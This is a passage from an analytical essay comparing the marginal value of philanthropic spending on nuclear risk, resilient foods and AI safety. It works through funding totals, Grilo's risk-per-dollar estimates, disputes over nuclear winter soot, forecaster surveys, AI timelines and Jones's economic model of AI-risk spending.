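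Government money is also hard to separate from other sources. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and some of the charities in the table.

### The totals side by side

| Field | Money counted | Per year | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Philanthropy, 2014–2020 | $47 million | about $330 million over seven years |
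| Nuclear risk | Philanthropy after MacArthur's exit | $35–42 million | |
| Nuclear risk | Carnegie Corporation alone | | about $180 million since 1983 |
| Nuclear risk | Governments, quality-adjusted | $1 billion (guess) | |
| Nuclear risk | Governments, all risk reduction | $10 billion (guess) | |
| Nuclear risk | US government, including weapons | $63.4 billion | |
| Resilient foods | Direct spending on preparation | | under $1 million by 2022 |
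| AI safety | Philanthropy, 2025 | $566 million | |
| AI safety | Philanthropy, expected in 2026 | $1.85 billion | $3.5 billion since 2007 |
| AI safety | Companies' own work, 2023 | about $34 million | |

The figure for resilient foods is the oldest of the totals that matter for the 2022 ratios, and it leaves out everything ALLFED has spent since. A complete total would also include spending by ALLFED UK, an independent sister charity with its own accounts, and exclude any money that passed between the two.

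### Did MacArthur's exit make the next nuclear dollar more valuable?

When a large funder leaves, some good projects lose funding, so the next donor should be able to do more good. Grilo thinks people overstate this effect because they look only at philanthropy. He starts from an earlier 80,000 Hours estimate that quality-adjusted spending on nuclear risk was between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and uses a mean of $4.04 billion. Losing all $47 million of private giving would cut that total by 1.2%. MacArthur's $15 million is about 0.4% of the total.

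His mean is probably too high for this purpose. The right method, as with an uncertain date of war, is to average 1/x over the range and invert the result, which gives about $2.5 billion. 80,000 Hours has since settled on $1 billion, which would make all private giving 4.7% of the total and MacArthur's share 1.5%. Even with these corrections, the figures do not support the idea that the exit transformed the field.

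Even counting only private money, the fall in giving raises the value of the next dollar only modestly. If giving fell from $47 million to $35 million, the next dollar does about a third more good, assuming logarithmic returns. If it fell only to $42 million, the next dollar does 12% more good. Both gains are small compared with the other uncertainties in this comparison, many of which are factors of ten or more.

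MacArthur's exit is also evidence about how much good the money was doing. An evaluation in February 2021 found no path to the foundation's longer-term goals within the time it had allowed. This is a reason to lower estimates of what doubling nuclear philanthropy would achieve, which could easily cancel the gain from reduced competition. The evidence is limited, though, because MacArthur's goal of ending the production of weapons material is much more ambitious than keeping a crisis hotline working.

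Toma expects the field to lose experts for good, and points out that MacArthur supported several organisations that had few other major funders. The logarithmic curve cannot represent this loss, because it treats a field that has shrunk to $35 million the same as one that has grown to $35 million. A grant that keeps a good organisation from closing may be worth far more than the average grant, though it may be worth less if the best people have already left.

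### What donors can do that governments will not

Commenters on Grilo's post object that he is measuring the wrong thing, because independent organisations receive very little money for nuclear risk even if governments spend billions on it. One commenter thinks many obvious projects have gone undone as a result, and that the most valuable grants will probably pay people to challenge, advise or lobby governments, work that governments cannot fund themselves.

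Grilo replies that there may be hidden reasons why nobody has funded the obvious projects. He also expects returns to diminish across all spending, since otherwise governments would fund the philanthropists' projects themselves. The first point is fair, and MacArthur's evaluation is an example of such a reason. The second is much weaker when the grant pays for criticism of the government, because a defence ministry is unlikely to fund a campaign against its own new missile. Toma similarly argues that governments pursue narrow national interests and need a check.

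Some evidence suggests that small grants have influenced large budgets. MacArthur says its early grantees helped create the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States worked to secure weapons material left behind by the Soviet Union. NTI says it persuaded the US government to carry out its 2022–2024 review of safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches. Both claims come from the organisations that would get the credit, and we can't tell from either what the government would have done anyway.

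Such successes can also be temporary. Toma lists the Iran nuclear deal and New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, among the field's achievements. But she considers a revival of the Iran deal unlikely and warns that New START will expire in February 2026 with no successor in prospect.

The two sides can look at the same budgets and disagree because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of changing policy from a 0.1% chance. Suppose a $500,000 project has a 1% chance of persuading a government to move $100 million a year, for five years, from a useless programme to a useful one. Its expected effect is $5 million of useful spending, ten times its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, the project only breaks even.

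The potential gain in this example grows with the government's budget. One of Grilo's critics therefore thinks more public spending can make private grants more valuable, provided donors can influence how the public money is spent and it isn't already reducing the risk.

80,000 Hours considers it unclear how modernising weapons affects the risk of war. Money that increases the danger should count towards the size of the risk, not towards the spending that reduces it. This is a good reason to leave most of the $63.4 billion out of x.

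The nuclear consortium funded about 2.4% of the projects it received, but that low rate doesn't settle whether the nuclear field needs more money. Low acceptance rates are also common in AI safety, which has far more money. A $1 million AI safety round that Manifund hosts through grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%. Reviewers there endorsed 91 applications, a figure more useful to a donor than the total received. A comparable count for the nuclear consortium would help show how quickly its returns fall.

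### One field, three marginal returns

Nuclear risk is an old field that mostly maintains what it has, so the formula should use annual spending:

marginal return = annual expected loss × d / (annual spending × ln 2)

where d is the share of the loss that a doubling of spending would remove. The table uses the 3.5 basis points a year that Anders Sandberg's inputs in the 2022 study imply for full-scale nuclear war. The 5% for d in the third column is invented. The last column works backwards, and gives the d at which the next nuclear dollar would match the study's 17.5 basis points per billion dollars for AI safety.

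| Money counted | Annual spending | Basis points per billion dollars if d is 5% | d needed to match AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $35 million | 7.2 | 12% |
| Quality-adjusted government spending | $1 billion | 0.25 | 347% |
| All government risk reduction | $10 billion | 0.025 | 3,470% |

Doubling the spending on a danger cannot remove more than 100% of it, so with Sandberg's inputs, a dollar spent on the same work as the $1 billion of quality-adjusted spending cannot match a dollar spent on AI safety. The study's survey model puts the annual loss at 25 basis points, which lowers the last column to 1.7%, 49% and 485%. Doubling the $1 billion would still have to remove about half of the danger to match AI safety.

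In the third column, private money looks almost 30 times as effective as quality-adjusted government money, but only because d is the same in every row. Doubling philanthropy adds $35 million a year, while doubling the quality-adjusted total adds $1 billion. If the dollars were equally useful, doubling philanthropy would achieve about a twentieth as much, so its d would be 0.25% instead of 5%. Its marginal return would then drop from 7.2 to about 0.36, close to the 0.25 in the row below.

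Grilo likewise argues that anyone who counts spending from only one source should also count only the part of the problem that this source can address. A donor can therefore use the $35 million figure, but only alongside an estimate of what another $35 million of private money would do.

The quality-adjusted total is the better choice for a grant to secure nuclear material, which governments already pay for. Private spending is more relevant for unofficial talks between rival powers or criticism of official policy. The consortium's $440,000 for Inter Mediate to strengthen crisis channels is an example. In Sandberg's model, such work would match AI safety if doubling nuclear philanthropy removed 12% of the annual danger. That would be an impressive result, since it is slightly more than the 10% reduction in potential damage that the 2022 study attributes to the nuclear winter research of the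 1980s.

The comparison with AI safety has changed, whichever total for nuclear risk a donor prefers. By Grilo's corrected figures, nuclear risk received about 35 times as much quality-adjusted money as AI safety in 2023. AI safety is expected to receive $1.85 billion in 2026. Grilo's $4.04 billion for nuclear risk is only about twice that, and the newer $1 billion figure is little more than half of it. AI safety receives about 50 times as much private giving as nuclear risk. 80,000 Hours judged nuclear risk to be probably less neglected than AI risk, citing at least $50 million of philanthropic spending on AI, but that judgement needs revisiting now that AI safety receives so much more.

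### The 2022 ratios with newer totals

The calculation here adjusts the published ratios by changing only the spending totals. It does not re-estimate what either field achieves. It keeps Denkenberger and colleagues' figures for the risks, the cost of the food programme and the effect of each doubling, along with any errors in the original ratios.

The $3.5 billion in Trace already exceeds the $3 billion forecast for AI safety, and the final total will be higher. At the pace expected for 2026, donors would reach $10 billion in about three and a half years. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) includes a scenario in which the total would be roughly $30 billion in 2034 if the field spent money as fast as the scenario allows. For resilient foods, $3 million and $10 million are guesses at the current total.

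Each cell gives the ratio to the next AI safety dollar, in the survey model first and in Sandberg's second.

| AI safety total | Resilient-food total | Next food dollar | Average dollar in the rest of the programme | Last food dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (published) | $1 million | 400 / 100 | 20 / 10 | 6 / 4 |
| $3.5 billion | $3 million | 156 / 39 | 18 / 9 | 7 / 5 |
| $3.5 billion | $10 million | 47 / 12 | 12 / 6 | 7 / 5 |
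| $10 billion | $10 million | 133 / 33 | 36 / 16 | 20 / 13 |
| $30 billion | $10 million | 400 / 100 | 107 / 49 | 60 / 40 |

As the food total grows, the next food dollar's lead over AI safety shrinks. The last dollar's return never falls relative to AI safety's, because the programme ends at the same total as before while AI safety's marginal return keeps falling. For a donor considering the whole programme, the uncertain food total matters less than it first appears. With AI safety at $3.5 billion, a food total of $10 million instead of $3 million lowers the average ratio by only about a third.

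Some AI safety money may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, covers AI's effects on young people. If only half of the $3.5 billion serves the goal, the relevant total is $1.75 billion and every ratio in the second and third rows is halved. Donors who adjust nuclear budgets for quality should do the same for AI safety, and should also add useful work by companies and governments, which would raise the total again. One of Grilo's critics suspects that a count of AI spending as broad as the nuclear one would reach into the billions.

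Changing only the spending figures favours resilient foods. Donors are probably giving more to AI safety partly because AI has become more capable and the danger seems closer. If so, the size of the AI risk should rise with the spending. If both tripled, AI safety's marginal return would not change.

### Can AI safety use the money well?

Using a logarithmic curve means assuming that organisations can spend each extra dollar on something useful. Chuzeville models what happens if donations grow faster than organisations can responsibly spend them. In his main scenario, donations to AI safety rise from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic become able to sell part of their stakes. The field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of that in 2028. About $20 billion is unspent by the end of 2032, and the field can't absorb a full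 year's donations until 2033.

He presents this as a scenario, not a forecast. The result depends on private company valuations and on when the owners can sell. A change of one percentage point in the combined stake of Anthropic's founders changes annual funding by about $326 million. The whole jump comes from two events that are likely to happen, or be delayed, together.

Chuzeville's starting point of $0.22 billion in funding for 2025, which uses a strict definition of AI safety, looks low beside other counts. Coefficient says it alone committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 is twice his model's estimate of what the field can absorb in 2028. Either funders are giving faster than organisations can use the money well, or much of the money falls outside his definition, or his estimate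 of capacity is too low.

The third possibility would shorten the backlog. His figures imply that capacity grows by about half each year. If capacity in 2028 were scaled to the $566 million in the funder table, it would be about $2.4 billion instead of $0.92 billion. At the same growth rate, the field could absorb $6.84 billion a year by 2031, two years earlier than in his scenario.

Funders' own figures show that they can give away more than they planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for coordinating grants, planned a first round of $15–25 million and now expects about $45 million. These totals show that evaluators found more projects they were willing to support, but not whether the last $10 million did nearly as much good as the first.

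The larger round also had problems. The head of the organisation that runs it said the process had "created confusion and uncertainty" and delayed decisions, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund did not go ahead. Schmidt Sciences, which supports academic research, was due to announce the results of two AI safety funding calls in summer 2026 but had named no recipients by November.

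Grantmakers may therefore be as scarce as good projects. The funders Manifund lists have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. At that rate, giving away $6.84 billion a year would take about 520 people. The workload is already uneven. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has publicly named three people for a programme that Manifund expects to give away $250 million.

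One response is to make grants much larger. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient has committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In September 2026, Coefficient invited people to start new organisations, with funding from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow. Large grants save staff time, but they make a lot of money depend on a few judgements.

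BlueDot Impact instead funds individuals. By November 2026 it had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to help people move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and almost 1,200 smaller grants averaging about $3,000. If these people stay in these fields, later donors will have more researchers and founders to support.

A backlog would strengthen EA Funds' case for helping to found organisations now. An extra dollar for an established organisation would mostly wait to be spent, and its return might be far below what the logarithmic formula predicts. But if a $1 million grant in 2026 led to a team that could use $3 million a year well from 2028 to 2032, the team would spend $15 million that might otherwise have gone unspent until after dangerous systems arrived.

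Money from different donors is not always interchangeable. In Chuzeville's scenario, the new money comes entirely from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, whose wealth depends on AI companies. Some organisations may be unwilling to take it. The Astralis Foundation, which is exploring work on oversight of AI companies, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. The supply of independent money may matter more than the field's total for scrutiny of these companies, just as private money matters more for work that challenges a government's nuclear policy. A donor who counts only the independent money would again have to estimate what doubling it would achieve, because the 2022 study's 3% is for doubling all work on AI safety.

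## How far do the estimates of nuclear and AI risk decide the answer?

Estimates of nuclear risk vary by factors of millions, even more than counts of the money spent on it. At one extreme, Vasco Grilo puts the chance of a nuclear war killing everyone at about 6 in a trillion per year, and thinks that even specialists greatly exaggerate it. He calculates that AI poses 60 million times as much extinction risk as nuclear war per dollar spent on reducing each risk. Grilo works as a contractor for ALLFED, and his conclusion doesn't serve his client's interests.

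### How Grilo arrives at 60 million

His nuclear figure combines two estimates. One multiplies three probabilities:

- a 1.31% annual chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in a war
- a 4.22% chance that such a war leaves the world with too little food
- a one-in-a-million chance that too little food leads to extinction

The product is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The 1.31% comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in January 2024 gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack before 2050. That annual rate is close to the historical one, since one year in 79 has had nuclear attacks. The 4.22% comes from a simulation of how many weapons would hit cities and how much smoke the fires would produce. Grilo bases the last step on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years.

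His other estimate, based on deaths in past wars, is 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year. He takes the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which is 5.9 × 10⁻¹² per year.

For AI, he starts with the same one-in-a-million rate for mammals. Species often die out when a new competitor arrives, and advanced AI could be one, so he raises the rate to 0.001% a year on his own judgement. That is 1.7 million times his nuclear figure. He then divides each risk by the money spent on it:

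(10⁻⁵ / 5.93 × 10⁻¹²) × ($4.04 billion / $114 million) ≈ 60 million

The ratio was about 85 million before a commenter prompted Grilo to count safety work at AI companies. But spending hardly matters at this scale. With the newer totals of $1.85 billion a year for AI safety and $1 billion for nuclear risk, the ratio is still about 900,000.

The weakest step is the one-in-a-million chance of extinction from famine. Another commenter objected that a species' average lifespan, on which this estimate rests, reflects how it fares overall, not how it fares when food runs out. Using that average implies that a nuclear war would add nothing to the ordinary risk of extinction. Grilo replied that humans normally produce so much food that only a severe shortage would make their situation like a typical mammal's. This isn't convincing, because a typical mammal species does not suddenly lose half its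 food. Grilo also cites Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter and guessed that the chance of extinction was 0.001% to 0.01%. That is 10 to 100 times higher, although Oman was considering a worse famine.

The geometric mean is also hard to defend. A third commenter argued that donors should use an ordinary average over every risk level they consider possible. If there is a 10% chance that the annual risk is at least 0.001%, the average is at least 0.0001%. The ordinary average of Grilo's two estimates is 47 times his geometric mean. Even a 1% chance that the true risk is one in a million per year would raise his figure by a factor of about 1,700.

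Grilo agrees with the principle but expects his estimate to remain extremely low. He says his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk of nuclear extinction for a group of skilled forecasters to be right about it. The commenter doesn't find this surprising, because when a model gives a tiny probability, nearly all the real risk may lie in something it left out, as banks discovered with mortgage securities in 2007. The low figure is therefore mostly evidence about the model. The commenter's argument is stronger, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

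### Risk per dollar leaves out what a dollar can do

Grilo's ratio compares only risk divided by spending. It leaves out d, the share of the risk that doubling spending would remove. A large risk that nobody could reduce would have a high risk per dollar, but the next dollar spent on it would achieve nothing.

Grilo acknowledges the omission but argues that nuclear projects could not plausibly be tractable enough to close the gap, and on his risk estimates he is right. The limits on d are roughly 1% and 100%. If d were 100% for nuclear work and 1% for AI safety, the ratio would fall from 60 million to 600,000. He also expects the best AI grants to be much less than 60 million times as cost-effective as nuclear ones, because reducing nuclear risk has indirect benefits.

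CEARCH has estimated part of what the ratio leaves out. It estimates that each dollar spent lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals removes 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the nuclear risk, so $10 million would remove 0.9%. CEARCH expects deeper research to lower this figure, and Grilo guesses that the real effect is only 1% as large, or 0.009% for $10 million.

With Anders Sandberg's inputs from the 2022 study, a $10 million grant would have to cut the risk of full-scale war by 0.25% for 20 years to match AI safety. CEARCH's estimate meets that threshold if the effect lasts that long, but Grilo's guess falls short by a factor of nearly 30. How well lobbying works therefore affects the choice for a donor who accepts Sandberg's view of the risk, but not for one who accepts Grilo's.

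### Harm that falls short of extinction

Grilo counts only extinction. One critic agrees that a nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone, and that donors who care about future generations should mostly fund work on AI. But the critic thinks Grilo misses most of the lasting harm, which a war could cause even without a nuclear winter. It could end international cooperation and liberal democracy in many countries, or lead governments to release biological weapons. If it destroyed the economies of NATO countries and their supply of computer chips, China might dominate the world while advanced AI was being developed, and one dictator's values could then become permanent.

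Even a small effect of this kind would outweigh the risk of extinction. If a full-scale war has a 0.5% chance each year and would make the long-term future 1% worse, the expected loss is 0.5 basis points a year, more than 8 million times Grilo's figure.

Grilo replies that the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-enabled rule this century might be below one in 100 million. He thinks donors could reduce that danger more cheaply by working on AI directly or strengthening democracy. He also complains that when analysts find a well-understood danger to be small, the discussion moves on to one that nobody understands. That does happen, and it's a good reason to distrust precise estimates of political harm. But the same distrust applies to his figure of one in 100 million, which is also a guess about a danger nobody understands.

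He considers a global collapse very unlikely because the largest first strike by any country could destroy only about 65,000 square kilometres, or 3.4% of the world's urban area. This figure is better evidence against the physical destruction of civilisation than against a breakdown of trade or government, because a small part of the world's urban area can contain most of the world's chip factories.

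He thinks civilisation would almost certainly recover if it collapsed. He also calculates that if humans died out, a species equally able to shape the future would probably evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable. A commenter noticed that he had ignored later asteroid impacts, and correcting this raised the chance of no recovery from about 0.00003% to 0.05%. The calculation assumes that such a species would take about 66 million years to evolve if nothing interrupted it, the time since the dinosaurs died out, but one case is very little evidence that it would take that long again.

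These disagreements largely explain why the estimates of damage from a full-scale war in the 2022 study differ so much. The survey answers averaged a loss of 42% of humanity's potential, while Sandberg chose 7%. The return on preventing war is proportional to this figure, so it is six times as high at 42% as at 7%.

The effect on resilient foods depends on the model. Using 42% in Sandberg's model raises the average return from about 1,300 to 7,900 basis points per billion dollars. Using 7% in the survey model lowers its return by only a third, because most of the benefit in that model comes from smaller food shortfalls. If war is as likely as Sandberg thinks, Marie Buhl's estimate of the nuclear risk this century would imply a loss of only about 0.5% per war.

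The two sides are much closer on the chance of famine. In *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2017) use a 0.3% annual chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war causes mass starvation in the United States, which gives 0.06% a year. Grilo's inputs give 0.055% a year for a worldwide food shortage. These are different events, but the similarity suggests that the main disagreement is about how a famine would affect the centuries after it.

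The answer also depends on how the lasting harm would happen. Preventing a war avoids all of it, whereas resilient foods can avoid only the part that comes from hunger. Grilo's critic says his objection applies less to measures that protect countries outside the war. If most of the damage comes from the destruction of NATO and Russia, his objection strengthens the case for preventing war but adds little to the case for resilient foods.

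Grilo has also tried to quantify indirect effects. In an earlier model, he assumed that a country's social and political conditions matter more for the future if its economy is larger. On that assumption, fully preventing food shocks from blocked sunlight between 2024 and 2100 would add 37 basis points to the value of the future, with a range from −73 to 199. But the model also implied that preventing famine in 59 of the 145 countries he studied, including China, would make the future worse. Grilo was unsure whether this trade-off was real, and the result is more a reason to doubt the model than to oppose preventing famine in those countries.

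### Would the smoke rise high enough?

The evidence on famine depends on soot. Burning cities would produce this black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling after a large war, and harmful cooling even after a war between India and Pakistan. Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, think severe effects are unlikely.

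Grilo adjusted results from both sides to compare how much soot reaches the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive power. Studies led by Brian Toon, one of the university scientists, imply about 2,150 tonnes. Studies led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos imply about 32 tonnes, 68 times less.

A 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues estimates how much food people would have at different levels of soot in the stratosphere. They assumed that people share food equally, eat the crops that now feed animals and waste nothing at home. In the second year after a nuclear war, each person would have 2,380 calories a day with 47 million tonnes of soot, and 1,080 with 150 million tonnes. Grilo interpolates between these figures and estimates that food would fall below the required 1,910 calories a day at about 84 million tonnes.

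At the average yield Grilo uses for attacks on cities, 121 kilotons, it would take about 320 explosions to reach that level under the higher soot estimate. Under the lower estimate, from Reisner at Los Alamos, it would take about 22,000, and the world had only 12,500 warheads in 2023. So if Reisner's figures are right, no war fought with today's weapons could cause a food shortage for the world as a whole. But Grilo's simulation allows for both estimates, and its average is slightly above the higher one, so his low extinction risk doesn't come from adopting Reisner's figures.

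Famine could start at a much lower level of soot if countries stopped trading. Food would run short at about 10 million tonnes, because many countries depend on imports while others have a surplus. Australia, for example, would grow 36% more food than usual in the second year of the 47-million-tonne scenario. Grilo concludes that, except in the worst cases, distribution would usually be the main problem and protecting trade would save more lives per dollar than developing new foods. In the 150-million-tonne scenario, the 4,400 explosions would themselves disrupt trade, and there would not be enough food to share.

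A commenter replied that governments would be less likely to ban food exports if they knew how to produce resilient foods. That is plausible, so the two approaches may work better together than either alone. Unequal distribution, though grim, also lowers the risk of extinction. If everyone received 1,000 calories a day, everyone would eventually starve, but if some countries kept their own harvests, their people would survive.

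The most authoritative review does not choose between the two groups. Congress requested the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), and its committee examined existing research without running any models. It found large uncertainties at every stage:

- **Fires:** Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, or how rubble and firefighting would affect the spread of fire.
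- **Smoke:** The proportion of black carbon is uncertain, as is how much soot rain would remove before it could rise.
- **Climate:** Most studies have tested only a few amounts of soot, and predictions about the oceans rely on a single model.
- **Food:** Few models can show how crops would respond to sudden cooling, and nobody can reliably predict how governments and markets would react.

These uncertainties add up along the chain, and the committee considered them greatest for the fires and the effects on society. It also criticised older studies for assuming that countries would use their whole arsenals, because they are more likely to use about half. Its own scenarios range from a single explosion to 2,000 warheads. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that at the launch the committee recommended focusing less on extreme cases and more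 on the "realm of possible outcomes".

The committee wants several teams to run the same scenarios and compare their results, as climate scientists already do. This would show whether the teams disagree because they assume different fires or because their models simulate the same fire differently. A United Nations panel is also due to report in 2027.

Ross sides with the university researchers. He argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy in which a first strike looks possible, and he criticises them for not working with civilian scientists. The laboratories' interests are a reason to check their work carefully, but not evidence about how high soot would rise. Ross also acknowledges that neither side has been politically neutral.

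For a donor, the dispute matters less than the factor of 68 suggests. An even chance that severe nuclear winter is impossible would halve the expected benefit of preparing for it, compared with being certain that it would follow a large war. In Sandberg's 2022 model, the average dollar spent on resilient food would then go from 10 times as effective as a dollar spent on AI safety to about 5 times. In the survey model, only about a fifth of the benefit would be lost. The reduction would be smaller if the original inputs already allow for some of this doubt.

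### What forecasters and specialists expect

Published estimates of nuclear and AI risk often refer to different outcomes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters and specialists debated the chance that nuclear war would reduce humanity to fewer than about 5,000 people. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

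| Source | Event | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, 2021–2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 88 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | Extinction by 2100 | | 0.074% |
| 13 nuclear specialists | Extinction by 2100 | | 0.55% |
| AI researchers | Existential catastrophe | 5% or 10% | |
| 2022 resilient-food study | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 5.4% | |
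| Buhl | Existential catastrophe this century | | 0.18% |
| Grilo | Extinction, per year, 2025–2050 | 0.001% | 0.0000000006% |

All the AI figures date from 2024 or earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI.

Many tournament participants thought extinction nearly impossible because people would survive on islands or in the Southern Hemisphere. Even so, the superforecasters' estimate of the annual extinction risk up to 2050 is about 600,000 times Grilo's. He thinks people tend to choose moderate probabilities when they don't understand an event, so they overestimate very small risks.

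Another oddity in the tournament results is that the superforecasters' average annual risk up to 2100 is 7.6 times their risk up to 2030, though they expected the number of warheads to rise by only about 6% by 2040. They may have expected wars to become more likely or more severe for other reasons. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast events this rare, including with Grilo's model.

The next table repeats his risk-per-dollar calculation with other estimates, using both his spending figures and the newer totals. The last two rows spread the study's 5.4% AI risk evenly over 100 years and include partial losses from a full-scale nuclear war.

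| Risk estimates | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk | Ratio per dollar, Grilo's spending | Ratio per dollar, newer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | 1.7 million | 60 million | 900,000 |
| Ord | 105 | 3,700 | 57 |
| Sandberg's 2022 model | 1.5 | 55 | 0.8 |
| 2022 survey model | 0.2 | 8 | 0.1 |

Using the newer spending figures, differences in tractability could reverse the ranking in every row except Grilo's. Estimates of risk therefore decide the choice only for donors who think lasting harm from nuclear war is almost impossible. Other donors also have to estimate what the money would achieve.

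### If advanced AI arrives first

Famine preparation is valuable only while people might need it. If advanced AI ended the danger of famine, or killed everyone, earlier preparation would have no further use. In the survey model, preparation is assumed to stay useful for 20 years. If advanced AI ended that period after five years, the benefit would fall to a quarter.

Sandberg's model is more sensitive because it assumes 75 years. The table shows the 2022 study's ratios of resilient foods to AI safety, recalculated with only the number of useful years changed.

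| Useful years | Survey model: average dollar | Survey model: last dollar | Sandberg's model: average dollar | Sandberg's model: last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (20 and 75) | 20 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 20 | 6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With only five useful years, AI safety does more good per dollar than resilient foods in Sandberg's model, both on average and for the last dollar. But the next dollar for resilient foods still does about 7 times as much good as one for AI safety, if the published ratio of 100 was right.

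Forecasts made in 2026 span most of the table's range. In July, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in October 2032, and a weaker version in 2028. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, using a more demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. A cutoff in 2032 would leave about six useful years, and one in 2050 about 24. But none of these forecasts covers when AI would make food preparation pointless, which could be much later.

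A donor who is unsure how many useful years a project will have should average the possibilities. With an even chance of 5 or 20 years, the average is 12.5, so the benefit is 37.5% lower than with a certain 20 years, instead of 75% lower with a certain 5. Preparation time also reduces the useful years. If a pilot plant takes two years to build and advanced AI arrives in five, only three useful years remain.

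Short timelines also raise the return on AI safety money given now, because fewer other donors will have contributed in time. But the money may achieve less if researchers have too little time to use it.

The risk of nuclear war may not be constant either. If competition over AI made nuclear war four times as likely, the next five years would carry as much risk as 20 ordinary years, and food preparation would keep all of its expected benefit.

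A war could in turn make AI more or less dangerous. Suppose it raised the 5.4% AI risk by a tenth, perhaps because a less careful government took the lead. Eliminating a 0.5% annual chance of war would then be worth another 0.27 basis points a year, compared with 3.5 for all the lasting damage in Sandberg's model. But a war that destroyed chip factories could also delay advanced AI and give safety researchers more time, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Adjusting for this effect could also count the same harm twice, because Denkenberger's broader definition of lasting damage already includes a war's effect on the values of advanced AI.

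### Would a government spend far more on AI safety?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend on reducing AI risk if it cares only about people alive today. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

This is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right amount to spend depends on how much risk the money would actually remove. Jones assumes that spending x lowers the risk to

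δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share that money can remove, and α determines how quickly it does so. In his main case, the risk is 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%.

With these inputs, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk, the best level of spending would be 7.2%. When he varies the inputs across 10 million simulations, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of cases, mostly those with a low risk or ineffective spending, the best choice is to spend nothing.

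The main result seems to fail its own cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If I correct for this and keep the other inputs, the best choice in the main case is to spend nothing. With an AI risk of 5%, the corrected answer is about 8% of GDP.

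Smaller sums are much easier to justify. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to defend. At $10 million per life, that spending pays for itself if it saves 10,000 expected lives, which means lowering each American's risk by about 0.003 percentage points. This works out to about 0.003 basis points per billion dollars. The 2022 study's estimate for AI safety, 17.5, is about 6,000 times higher. But Jones assumes an effectiveness of only about 0.001 for the first dollar, which is too low to justify even the $100 billion. Estimates of what AI safety money achieves therefore differ by far more than the gap between a 1% and a 5% risk.

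*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) cites Jones's model as evidence that spending should be thousands of times higher. A commenter replied that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life Jones uses. A government deciding how to protect its own citizens can reasonably use Jones's figure, but it sets far too low a bar for a donor who can give anywhere. Resilient foods would also meet that bar, at an estimated $0.20 to $400 per life for smaller food shortfalls, so the donor can't use it to decide which field should come first.

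## How can estimates be compared when their evidence is so different?

The estimates for resilient foods and AI safety are each the product of several numbers, and the evidence for those numbers ranges from factory records to guesses. People can measure some of the numbers, such as crop yields in low light, the time it takes to convert a factory, or the total of a funder's grants. They can model others by combining measurements with a theory of how something works, as climate scientists do with smoke. They have to rely on judgment for the rest.

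| Field | Link in the chain | Class | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods | Money pays for plans, trials and pilot plants | Measured | Grant totals, building costs |
| | The methods produce food | Measured | Yields, factory conversion times |
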